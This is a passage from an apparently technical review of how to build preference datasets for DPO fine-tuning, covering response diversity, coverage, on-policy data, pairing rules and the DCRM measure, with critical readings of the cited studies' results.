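Varied responses to a prompt are more likely to include a good answer that clearly differs from the rejected one. If a model solves a problem in one of every five attempts, two attempts include one right and one wrong answer 32% of the time, while eight attempts include at least one of each 83% of the time. Developers can measure variety by the spread of scores within a prompt, the number of distinct final answers or the average distance between response embeddings.

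Using varied generators keeps the trained model from learning one generator's habits. Testing how accurately a habit, such as using bullet points, predicts which response won measures this better than counting the generators.

Varied labellers represent different preferences and reduce the effect of any one judge's biases. Language-model judges can favor length, formatting or responses from models similar to themselves, as Curci and colleagues note. The usual measure is how often two labellers agree. Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair with an independent reward model, which agreed with the recorded label on only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of the five datasets. The disagreements could be near-ties, or errors by the reward model or the original labeller. There is little evidence on how a wider range of labellers affects the trained model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their reward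 model with a weaker one, scores on open-ended tasks fell by 1.2 to 2.2 points, but that test did not compare one labeller with many.

### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the kinds of response that the trained model could or should produce. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, make a strong claim about it. Let D_u be the distribution that supplies the two responses in a pair before anyone labels them, and let y_h be an excellent response that D_u never supplies. According to their Theorem 4.1, a gradient step on the DPO loss then leaves the probability of y_h unchanged:

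$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h \mid x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h \mid x) \quad \text{if } y_h \notin \mathrm{supp}(\mathcal{D}_u)$$

DPO plainly changes how models answer new prompts. Taken literally, the theorem would mean that DPO hardly affects these answers, because a long response to a new prompt has almost certainly never appeared in the training pairs.

The proof explains the discrepancy. Write f(x, y) for the log-ratio of a response, log(π_θ/π_ref). Pan and colleagues model a training step with learning rate α as

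$$f_{t+1}(x,y) = f_t(x,y) - \alpha\, g_t(x,y)$$

where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to that response's own log-ratio. In effect, every response has its own adjustable number, as in an enormous table. A response that never appears in a pair has g = 0, so its entry stays where it was.

A language model has no such table. All its log-ratios depend on the same weights, so a step that changes the weights for one response changes others as well. To a first approximation, the log-ratio of an unseen response y moves by

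$$\Delta f(x,y) \approx -\alpha \sum_{(x',y')} g(x',y')\; \nabla_\theta f(x,y) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x',y')$$

The sum runs over the responses in the data. The dot product is large and positive when the same adjustment of the weights would raise both log-ratios. If the chosen responses tend to open with a one-sentence answer, training also raises the probability of other responses that open this way, including responses to prompts outside the dataset. This effect lets DPO generalize, but it also spreads unwanted patterns.

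The theorem's exact equality can fail even for a tabular policy, because probabilities have to sum to 1. Suppose a policy gives the chosen response a probability of 10%, the rejected one 60%, and a third one, absent from the data, 30%. A step that adds 0.1 to the chosen response's log-probability and subtracts 0.1 from the rejected one's lowers the total probability to 95.3%. Rescaling to 100% then raises the third response from 30% to 31.5%.

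A weaker claim holds despite both objections. The DPO loss has no term for a response that never appears in the data, so any change in that response's probability, in either direction, is a side effect. For responses that do appear, Pan and colleagues show, under the same assumption of separate log-ratios, that the probability rises when the response wins more often in the data than the model predicts and falls when it wins less often. For example, a good response that wins 70% of its comparisons becomes less likely if the model's implicit rewards predict 80%.

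*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the data cover only policies close to the reference model, some policy can satisfy DPO's accuracy condition on the data and still score minus infinity on the RLHF objective. This can happen because the RLHF penalty applies to whatever the policy writes, while the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so it doesn't penalize a policy for shifting probability to text that the reference model would never write. A similar result holds for IPO. The proofs don't show how often training finds such a policy.

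### On-policy responses and responses from other models

Responses are on-policy if they come from the model being trained and off-policy if they come from other models or from people. This is separate from when the developer collects them. Liu and colleagues distinguish offline learning from a fixed dataset, online learning from data generated during training, and active learning, in which the model selects which comparisons to send to annotators. Offline pairs sampled from the SFT model start out on-policy but become off-policy as training changes the model.

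The main argument for on-policy data is that it contains text the model is likely to write, including its actual mistakes. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argued for it in 2024, writing in their paper's title that preference fine-tuning "should leverage suboptimal, on-policy data". *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. If each batch exceeds a threshold size, an update brings the policy close to its target, and the updated policy produces data with better coverage, which reduces the error of the next update. This argument doesn't require the model to explore deliberately.

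Other models can supply responses that the model in training would almost never write. If it solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, getting a correct solution by sampling from it takes a lot of compute.

Pan and colleagues tested mixtures of the two sources on an 8-billion-parameter model, the SFT version of Tülu 3. Their base data came from UltraFeedback, and they added rejected responses sampled from the model itself. They did this for chosen responses of high quality and of low quality, as scored by a reward model:

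| Quality of chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| High | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| High | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Low | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Low | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Low | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Mixing in a small share of on-policy data added almost 5 points on the chat benchmark when the chosen responses were good, and about 2 points when they were poor. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies good data but cannot make up for bad data. The gain is fairly reliable, since each score averages three runs and their best purely off-policy dataset reached only 36.5. But the same mixtures lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 2 points, a drop the paper doesn't discuss. Raising the on-policy share from 10% to 20% brought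 no further gain. They didn't test larger shares, citing earlier reports that relying heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

In a second theorem, Pan and colleagues keep the chosen responses fixed and replace every rejected response with a fresh one from the current policy. They show that, for small β, DPO then approximately reduces to SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for leaving the reference model. Near the start of training, every pair has a weight of about one half, so DPO pushes down each rejected response about equally hard. If those responses come from the policy itself, DPO pushes each one down in proportion to how often the policy generates it. This has no net effect because the probabilities must still sum to 1, so only the pull toward the chosen responses remains.

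Their experimental results are roughly consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and further SFT on the chosen responses scored 35.8. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The two methods' scores on the other four benchmarks differed by less than a point on both datasets.

The theorem also helps explain why DPO and further SFT gave such different results in the Olmo 3 development experiment, where the rejected responses came from a far weaker model. The effect of lowering those responses' probability did not cancel out, because the policy would seldom have written them. Rejected responses add most to what SFT would teach when they differ systematically from the policy's usual output. The theorem does not cover standard online DPO, in which the chosen response also comes from the current policy and only the preference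 label distinguishes it from the rejected one.

### Refreshing the pairs during training

Online DPO keeps the data on-policy by generating new pairs as the model changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cycle of generation, scoring, pairing and training, to which Zhang and colleagues add an update of the reference model:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
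2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Make the highest-scoring response the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response the rejected one.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Copy the updated policy into the reference model, and begin again with new responses.

The cycle again requires a reward model and repeated text generation, which DPO had removed, although it still needs no critic network. Once the reference model is updated, β controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy near its state at the last update, so the policy's total distance from the original SFT model can keep growing.

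Zhang and colleagues measured the computation in exaFLOPs, each of which is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. They trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds on Anthropic's dialogue prompts. "Objective tasks" in the table are nine benchmarks with definite answers, and language-model judges scored the open-ended ones:

| Method | Prompts answered per round | Pairs used for training | Cost (exaFLOPs) | Objective tasks | Open-ended tasks |
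|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | all | all | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 |
| Best 30% of pairs | all | 30% | 10.8 | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| DOTA | 30% | 30% | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| Random prompts | 30% | 30% | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |

The difference between the first two rows implies that training on every pair took about 13 of the 19.8 exaFLOPs, and generating and scoring the responses took about 7. Discarding pairs after generating them therefore saves only part of the computation. DOTA, the researchers' own method, also avoids most of the generation by choosing prompts before the model answers them. It matched training on all pairs with less than a third of the computation. On two smaller Qwen3 models, it came within 0.3 points of full training on the objective tasks.

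DOTA has to guess which prompts will produce useful pairs. It first generates pairs for a random 3% of the prompts and uses them to adjust the embedding model, so that prompts whose pairs resemble each other lie close together. It then groups all the prompts into clusters, samples a few from each cluster it selects, and scores the resulting pairs by what the paper calls preference perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

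The score is high when the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. DOTA sets each cluster's priority to its average score plus a bonus that shrinks as it samples more from that cluster, so it favors clusters where the model ranks responses badly but still returns to those it has sampled less.

Zhang and colleagues justify the score as an estimate, requiring little compute, of how large a gradient the pair will produce. They update the reference model whenever the log-ratios of a pair drift too far apart, at a gap of about 3.2 with their settings. The weight in the DPO gradient then stays between 0.42 and 0.58, so they reasonably treat it as constant. However, the size of the remaining gradient depends on how sensitive the two log-probabilities are to the model's parameters, and a large difference between the log-probabilities does not by itself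 make that gradient large. The score also ignores length. Long responses have lower probabilities than short ones, so a long chosen response paired with a short rejected one tends to score highly regardless of what the model has learned. The evidence for the score is therefore mainly its results. Updating the reference model only once per pass through the data gave almost the same results, within 0.3 points on all three models.

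In one of their comparisons, taking the same number of prompts from every cluster improved on random selection by only 0.1 to 0.4 points across the three models. Always taking the cluster with the highest score improved on it by 0.4 to 1.6 points, and DOTA, which combines the two aims, improved on it by 2.7 to 3.5. Covering topics evenly helped little by itself here, although a random sample from a large pool is already fairly varied.

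Every DPO method in the study generates its pairs online, so the results show how to make online training more efficient but not how much it improves on training with a fixed dataset. Many projects can also reuse a fixed dataset, which spreads out the work of generating its pairs.

### Two fixed generators

Developers who use other models' responses have to decide how many models to use. The option that needs the fewest resources is to use two and label the larger model's response as chosen in every pair, which removes the need for a judge. This shortcut is based on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a consistent difference in quality is enough to learn from. Curci and colleagues tested how well the shortcut works.

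Their theoretical objection concerns spurious features, which are properties such as length or formatting that predict the label without making a response better. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, and guess that the response with the feature is the chosen one, tossing a coin when both or neither have it. If the larger model's responses show the feature at a rate p_c and the smaller model's at a rate p_r, the guess is right with probability

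$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

The absolute value covers the case where the absence of the feature is the better clue. With rates of 80% and 20%, the chosen response alone has a list in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and the rejected response alone in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The remaining 32% are ties, of which the coin gets half right. The total is 64% + 16% = 80%, without any reference to whether the answers are correct. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, since the rates belong to the two models. (Curci and colleagues assume that the models write independently, but the formula needs only the average rates.)

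Overall rates can also hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses lists in 80% of mathematics answers and 20% of coding answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. If the data contain equal numbers of mathematics and coding answers, list use doesn't predict the label across the whole dataset, but it does predict it 80% of the time within each subject, and a language model can easily tell mathematics from code.

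How much would DPO exploit such a clue? Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimizes the loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two fixed distributions, π_w and π_l:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the two generators differed only in how often they used lists, 80% against 20%, this policy would multiply the odds of a list by 16 at β = 1. A model that initially used lists half the time would then use them 94% of the time, more often than either generator. A smaller β would strengthen the effect. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the optimum amplifies every difference between the generators, whether or not it is worth learning.

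For their experiments, Curci and colleagues started from the preference dataset built for OLMo2-1B, a small open model. Its responses come from many models, and a language-model judge ranked them. They kept its prompts, replaced the responses with those of two models from the same family, and trained OLMo2-1B on each version for 1,000 steps:

| Training data | Change in average of four benchmarks |
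|---|---|
| Many generators with a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | +0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | +0.67 |
| OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B | −0.44 |
| OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B | −0.88 |
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | −0.53 |
| Average of the five two-generator datasets | −0.14 |

They also trained six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The original dataset raised every model's average over seven benchmarks. Data from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B lowered the average for three models and raised it less than the original dataset did for the other three.

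Other measurements suggest that the models had learned the shortcut. During training, they ordered the two-generator pairs correctly more often than the original pairs, by about 27%, yet they did worse on the benchmarks. In the Qwen3 and Gemma2 datasets, the chosen response was the longer one in 81% to 87% of pairs, against 55% in the original data. The OLMo2 datasets lacked this length bias but still gave poor results, so the researchers looked at formatting. They recorded 11 features of the answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and answer markers, and trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers using only those features. It scored 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for another, where chance is 50%.

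This evidence is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove that formatting caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues did not remove the features and retrain, because they considered that impractical for such varied data. The gap between +4.80 and −0.14 also reflects more than the number of generators, because the original data used a judge and a different set of models. High learning rates badly damaged models trained on the two-generator data, so the researchers searched lower rates for those datasets than for the original. This helped the two-generator data, so it can't explain the worse results.

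### More generators without a judge

If generators' fixed habits are the problem, using more generators should reduce it even without a judge. Curci and colleagues show that how accurately a spurious feature predicts the label then depends on the average difference between the model that writes the chosen response and the one that writes the rejected response. When these models vary from pair to pair, their habits can partly cancel, but they cancel fully only if the feature is unrelated to quality. For example, if stronger models generally write longer answers, length still predicts the label however many models are used.

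They tested this with nine generators. Since size is a poor guide to quality across model families, they sorted the nine into three tiers by benchmark scores in mathematics, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, drew a model from each, and labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen. They also built a dataset from seven of the earlier generators that kept the original rule of preferring the larger model's side. The table gives the change in each trained model's average over seven benchmarks:

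| Trained model | Two generators (average) | Seven generators, ranked by size | Nine generators, ranked by benchmarks | Original data with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Nine generators raised the average above the two-generator level for three of the four models, but the ranking rule also changed, so the gain can't be credited to diversity alone. The seven-generator column is a fairer test because it keeps the rule based on size. Its gains over two generators are 0.24 to 0.39 points for three models, with a slight loss for the fourth. Chance could account for some of these small differences.

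Most of the improvement with nine generators was on IFEval, the test of instruction following. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points there and lost an average of 0.9 on the other six benchmarks. The method also only partly removes the shortcut. Top-tier models always write chosen responses, bottom-tier models always write rejected ones, and only middle-tier models write both, so a network that learned to recognize all nine could still predict every label.

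Using a judge avoids this, because any model's response can win or lose depending on the prompt. All four models did best with the judged data. Using a judge also starts with collecting responses from several generators, so a developer can begin with the cheaper, unjudged version and add judgments later.

### UltraMix: combining datasets

Another way to get varied prompts and generators is to combine existing datasets, as Djuhera and colleagues did with five open ones. TuluDPO and ORPO are general-purpose, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer concentrate on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks.

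They first compared the datasets by training two models on each with the same settings. TuluDPO, the dataset behind Tülu 3, gave both models their best average over 14 benchmarks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then labeled every pair with the task category, the difficulty of the prompt and how clearly it was written, and a smaller reward model scored both responses. Chosen responses generally scored higher when the prompt was better written.

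They built their own mixture, UltraMix, from these annotations in three steps:

1. From all five datasets, they kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that was more than "very easy", where the reward model also preferred the chosen response. They dropped pairs whose chosen response scored in the bottom quarter of its dataset. For the code dataset, they kept only the top fifth, so that programming would not dominate. After they removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained.
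2. This version was weak in code and instruction following, so they added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, requiring only that the reward model agree with the label.
3. They added 3,000 pairs that asked for information or reasoning, with high-scoring responses but prompts of only average quality.

The final 190,000 pairs are 30% fewer than TuluDPO contains. The average scores over the 14 benchmarks were:

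| Model | SFT only | TuluDPO | UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | UltraMix, 190,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 62.1 |

Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on six other open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Across all eight models, the final mixture beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points. This consistent lead is good evidence that a smaller, carefully selected dataset can outperform a larger one.

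It is much weaker evidence for diversity itself. The first step improved the prompts, removed doubtful labels and changed the balance of tasks at the same time. The second step added more data, shifted the balance again and dropped the requirement for good prompts. Djuhera and colleagues report that filtering by quality, task or reward alone was not enough. This supports combining the criteria but doesn't measure what diversity contributed.

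The last step raised each of the eight models' averages by 0.2 to 0.7 points, but it is unclear what changed in the data. The recipe adds only 3,000 pairs, which doesn't fit the published task shares. Between the second and third versions, requests for information rise from 33.4% to 38.7% of the data and mathematics falls from 22.1% to 19.6%. Those shifts would take about 11,000 more information-seeking pairs and about 4,000 fewer mathematics pairs, and adding 3,000 pairs can't produce either. To separate the effects of diversity and quality, an experiment would have to vary the mix of tasks while holding fixed the number of pairs, prompt quality and response scores.

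## Forming pairs from the sampled responses

Sampling several responses to a prompt and scoring them produces a ranking, but the DPO loss takes two responses at a time. A ranking of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6, seven give 21 and sixteen give 120. A developer who samples seven responses to a prompt and keeps one pair leaves 20 comparisons unused.

### What the other pairs add

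The other 20 pairs contain information about the middle of the ranking. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so the net push on a response is proportional to its wins minus its losses. With all 21 pairs, the responses ranked first to seventh get pushes in the proportions 6, 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 and −6. With only the best-worst pair, those two responses get equal and opposite pushes and the other five get no direct push, even though the second-best may be nearly as good as the best.

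The six comparisons between neighbours in a ranking of seven responses imply the other fifteen, so the 21 pairs are not independent evidence. A single scoring error can also mislabel several pairs. If a reward model ranks the worst response first, all six pairs containing that response are wrong. Using every pair also gives a prompt with seven responses 3.5 times as many pairs as a prompt with four, whether or not it should have more influence.

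The extra work depends on how the developer trains and labels. A simple program that processes each of the 21 pairs separately runs 42 responses through the model, instead of 2 for a single pair. Only seven of those responses are distinct, so a program that computes each log-probability once and reuses it does about 3.5 times the work of a single pair. A reward model scores responses one at a time, so it produces seven scores however many pairs the developer forms. Human raters who compare responses directly may have to make up to 21 judgments. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats labeling as a budgeting problem. Developers commonly generate a few responses and label either one pair or all of them, but the paper proposes generating a larger pool and labeling only the most informative pairs.

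A developer could also get 21 pairs by forming one for each of 21 different prompts. This requires at least 42 responses instead of seven, but it covers more tasks, and an error in scoring one response affects only one pair.

### Pairing rules

Suppose a reward model gives seven answers the scores 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Four common ways of pairing them give quite different data:

| Rule | Pairs | Average score gap | Smallest possible gap |
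|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Best against a random other response | 1 | 4.3 | 1 |
| All pairs | 21 | 3.5 | 1 |
| All pairs with a gap of at least 4 | 10 | 5.3 | 4 |

Pairs with small score gaps are more likely to be mislabeled. If each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, two responses whose true scores differ by 1 are ranked in the wrong order 24% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a true difference of 4. Requiring a minimum gap therefore removes many wrong labels while keeping some responses from the middle of the ranking. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DPO on all pairs as a possible baseline because it gives the model a wider range of comparisons, including those between suboptimal responses.

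Developers still usually pair the best response with the worst. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) samples four responses to each prompt from the SFT model and scores them with a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b. If several responses tie for the lowest score, it may pair two of them with the same chosen response. To limit length bias, it discards any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

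*BEACON* (2025) compares generating a fixed 16 samples per prompt with an adaptive method that starts with three and decides after each whether another is worth generating, up to 16. Both methods drop a prompt if all its responses get the same score. The adaptive method tends to need fewer samples in later rounds of DPO. Sampling more responses tends to raise the best score and lower the worst, which raises the question of whether more extreme pairs are better for training.

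### Seven points in the reward distribution

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that they often aren't. The experiments used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one after SFT on chat data and the other the instruction-tuned release. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language-model judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. Length control corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

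With few samples, best against worst worked well for all four models:

| Model | Before DPO | Best and worst of 2 | Best and worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

Beyond five samples, the results fluctuated or declined. To find out why, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. For each prompt, they kept seven responses, those with the lowest and highest scores and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses make 21 pairs, and each kind of pair became a separate dataset. The researchers trained each of the four models separately on each dataset, producing 84 policies.

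Pairing the responses at μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five responses. None of the 84 policies did worse than the model it started from, but pairs with small gaps helped much less. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached only 34.6% when the chosen response was at μ + 2σ and the rejected one at μ + σ.

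A further test on the same model used 400 samples per prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates for two choices of the chosen response:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | not applicable |

When Xiao and colleagues used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, rejected responses anywhere from μ − 2σ to μ gave win rates within a point of each other. That difference is too small to rank these options with 805 questions and one training run each. Win rates were much lower when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one or was nearly as good as the chosen one. These results support a looser rule better than they support the paper's conclusion that taking the rejected response from μ − 2σ is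 critical.

The 21 combinations don't include pairing the best response with a random one, but the same table allows an indirect estimate. If scores are normally distributed, about two-thirds of random responses lie within one standard deviation of the mean, mostly in the range that works well. About one in six lies above μ + σ, where results are poor. Pairing the best response with a random one would therefore probably work somewhat worse than pairing it with a response at μ, but better than pairing it with the worst response when there are hundreds of samples.

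### When the rule makes a difference

The worst of a few samples is usually not extreme. For normally distributed scores, the expected minimum of five samples is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. It passes μ − 2σ only at about 28 samples. Setting this arithmetic beside the best-against-worst results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows a rough match:

| Samples per prompt | Expected lowest score | Win rate, best against worst |
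|---|---|---|
| 2 | μ − 0.56σ | 31.9 |
| 5 | μ − 1.16σ | 45.2 |
| 20 | μ − 1.87σ | 46.9 |
| 60 | μ − 2.32σ | 43.0 |
| 200 | μ − 2.75σ | 43.1 |
| 400 | μ − 2.97σ | 42.0 |

The win rate peaks at 20 samples and is lower at 60, and the expected minimum passes μ − 2σ between the two. (In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues approximate the expected minimum as μ − σ√(2 log n). This formula is accurate only for very large n, and it would put the crossing at seven or eight samples.)

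With four or five samples, then, a developer gains nothing by aiming for μ − 2σ instead of picking the lowest-scoring response. If the mean and standard deviation come from those same scores, no score can lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest-scoring response is always the closest to μ − 2σ.

The arithmetic also explains a result from the extended test with 200 samples, in which rejected responses at μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ did about as well as the minimum. Under a normal distribution, only about one prompt in four would have a response below μ − 3σ, so the response closest to either point is often the minimum itself.

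For larger samples, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all n responses and rejecting the worst of five random ones. They call the worst of five a stand-in for μ − 2σ, though on average it lies closer to μ − σ. The method still works, as expected given how little the results vary in the middle of the table. All four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. The method also worked with a second reward model, Skywork, although the improvement eventually levelled off.

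The measured gain depends on the baseline. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.1% with 400 samples and a rejected response at μ − 2σ, against 45.2% in the researchers' own run with five samples. An earlier paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, had reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO with five samples. Against that baseline, the gain is 0.9 points for 80 times as many samples. SimPO itself had reached 53.7% with five samples. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the 400-sample model scored 37.3%, against 35.2% for the earlier DPO model. Scores on four academic benchmarks, including GSM8K, hardly changed between 5 and 200 samples. The extra samples seem worthwhile mainly for a developer who cares about chat quality and can generate text cheaply.

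### Reward-model errors at the extremes

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest also selects for large errors by the reward model. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, error then accounts for half the distance between the mean score and either the top or the bottom score, however many responses the developer samples.

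Ordinary errors of this kind don't explain why performance fell. If they were the only errors, the lowest-scoring response would still have the lowest expected quality and the true gap within a pair would keep growing with n, so the decline must come from something else about the tail. One possibility is that the lowest of several hundred responses is often broken text that the language model almost never writes, which would be easy to separate from a good response and would teach the model little. Another is that the reward model is especially unreliable on such unusual responses. The published win rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

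Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting. Of the six datasets whose training loss they recorded, the one pairing the best response with the worst had the lowest loss but not the best result, which fits the idea that these pairs are too easy for the policy. They also argue that a large difference between reward-model scores saturates the logistic function and so weakens the training signal. This is less convincing because the logistic function in the DPO loss takes the difference between implicit rewards, which starts at zero for every pair whatever the reward model's scores. A wide score gap can weaken the signal only indirectly, by making the two responses easier for the policy to separate.

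They do acknowledge that their approach needs a strong reward model and that errors in that model can bias the results. They also report that the average score of the three top-ranked responses rises with more samples. This is weak evidence that quality rises, since taking the top three of a larger group raises the average even if the scores are mostly error.

### Separating wanted from unwanted differences

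Two responses with very different scores often differ in spurious features as well as in quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a measure of how much of the total difference in a pair is worth learning. The name stands for distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

In the numerator, r_Δ represents the wanted differences. It is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The reward model is separate, so r_Δ is not the margin in the DPO loss. The denominator represents all the differences. Its first term, e_Δ, is the edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. Its second term, p_Δ, is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model.

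A score gap of 0.04, typical for the reward model that Huang and Goyal used, gives a numerator of about 0.01. If the two responses differ by 20 tokens and by 10 in log-probability, DCRM is 0.01/31, or about 0.00032. If they differ by 400 tokens and by 80 in log-probability, DCRM is 0.01/481, or about 0.00002. The first pair's DCRM is more than 15 times as high, although both pairs have the same score gap.

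The measure is crude because the denominator also counts wanted differences. Correcting every fact in an answer changes many tokens, which increases e_Δ just as a change of tone would. Neither distance accounts for length, so the measure also tends to favor pairs of short responses.

Huang and Goyal first tested whether datasets with a higher average DCRM produce better models. The datasets differed in where the responses came from and how the researchers selected the pairs. DCRM's correlation with improvement was 0.59 on AlpacaEval, 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations. Each part of the formula also predicted improvement on AlpacaEval, with correlations of 0.43 for the score gap, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. DCRM was therefore only slightly better at predicting improvement than the difference in log-probability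 alone. Some of the correlation may come from on-policy data, since pairs that a model wrote itself had the highest DCRM and may work well for other reasons.

A more direct test kept the pool of responses fixed and changed only the pairing rule. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt from each source and selected either the pair with the largest score gap or the pair with the highest DCRM. They call the second rule best-of-N² pairing, because N responses from each of two models make N × N possible pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

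| Trained model | Source of the responses | Largest score gap | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Itself | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Itself | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 19.4 | 21.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-2B | Itself | 27.0 | 28.1 |
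| Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B | 23.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 26.1 |

DCRM did at least as well in all nine comparisons, with an average gain of 1.8 points, and it did better in seven of the nine on Arena-Hard. This is fairly good evidence for the rule, at least for small chat models. The rule adds little computation, since the reward scores usually exist already and edit distances are fast to compute. However, it reduces the score gap. When LLaMA-3.2-1B wrote its own responses, the average gap fell by 15% and the difference in log-probability fell by 47%.

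Removing the terms one at a time gave mixed results for LLaMA-2-7B trained on its own responses. Without the score gap, the rule picks the two most similar responses, and the win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%. Without edit distance, the win rate rose to 24.0%, but the scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench fell. Huang and Goyal find that using only the score gap and edit distance takes less compute and often works about as well as the full formula.

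They also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs per dataset. They counted a difference as wanted if it concerned a quality such as helpfulness or truthfulness and favored the chosen response. Selecting pairs by DCRM changed the share of wanted differences from 41.8% to 41.5% when LLaMA-2-7B wrote the responses, and from 37.8% to 39.1% when Mistral-7B wrote them. These changes are too small to show that better-targeted differences explain the higher win rates.

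### Editing the losing response

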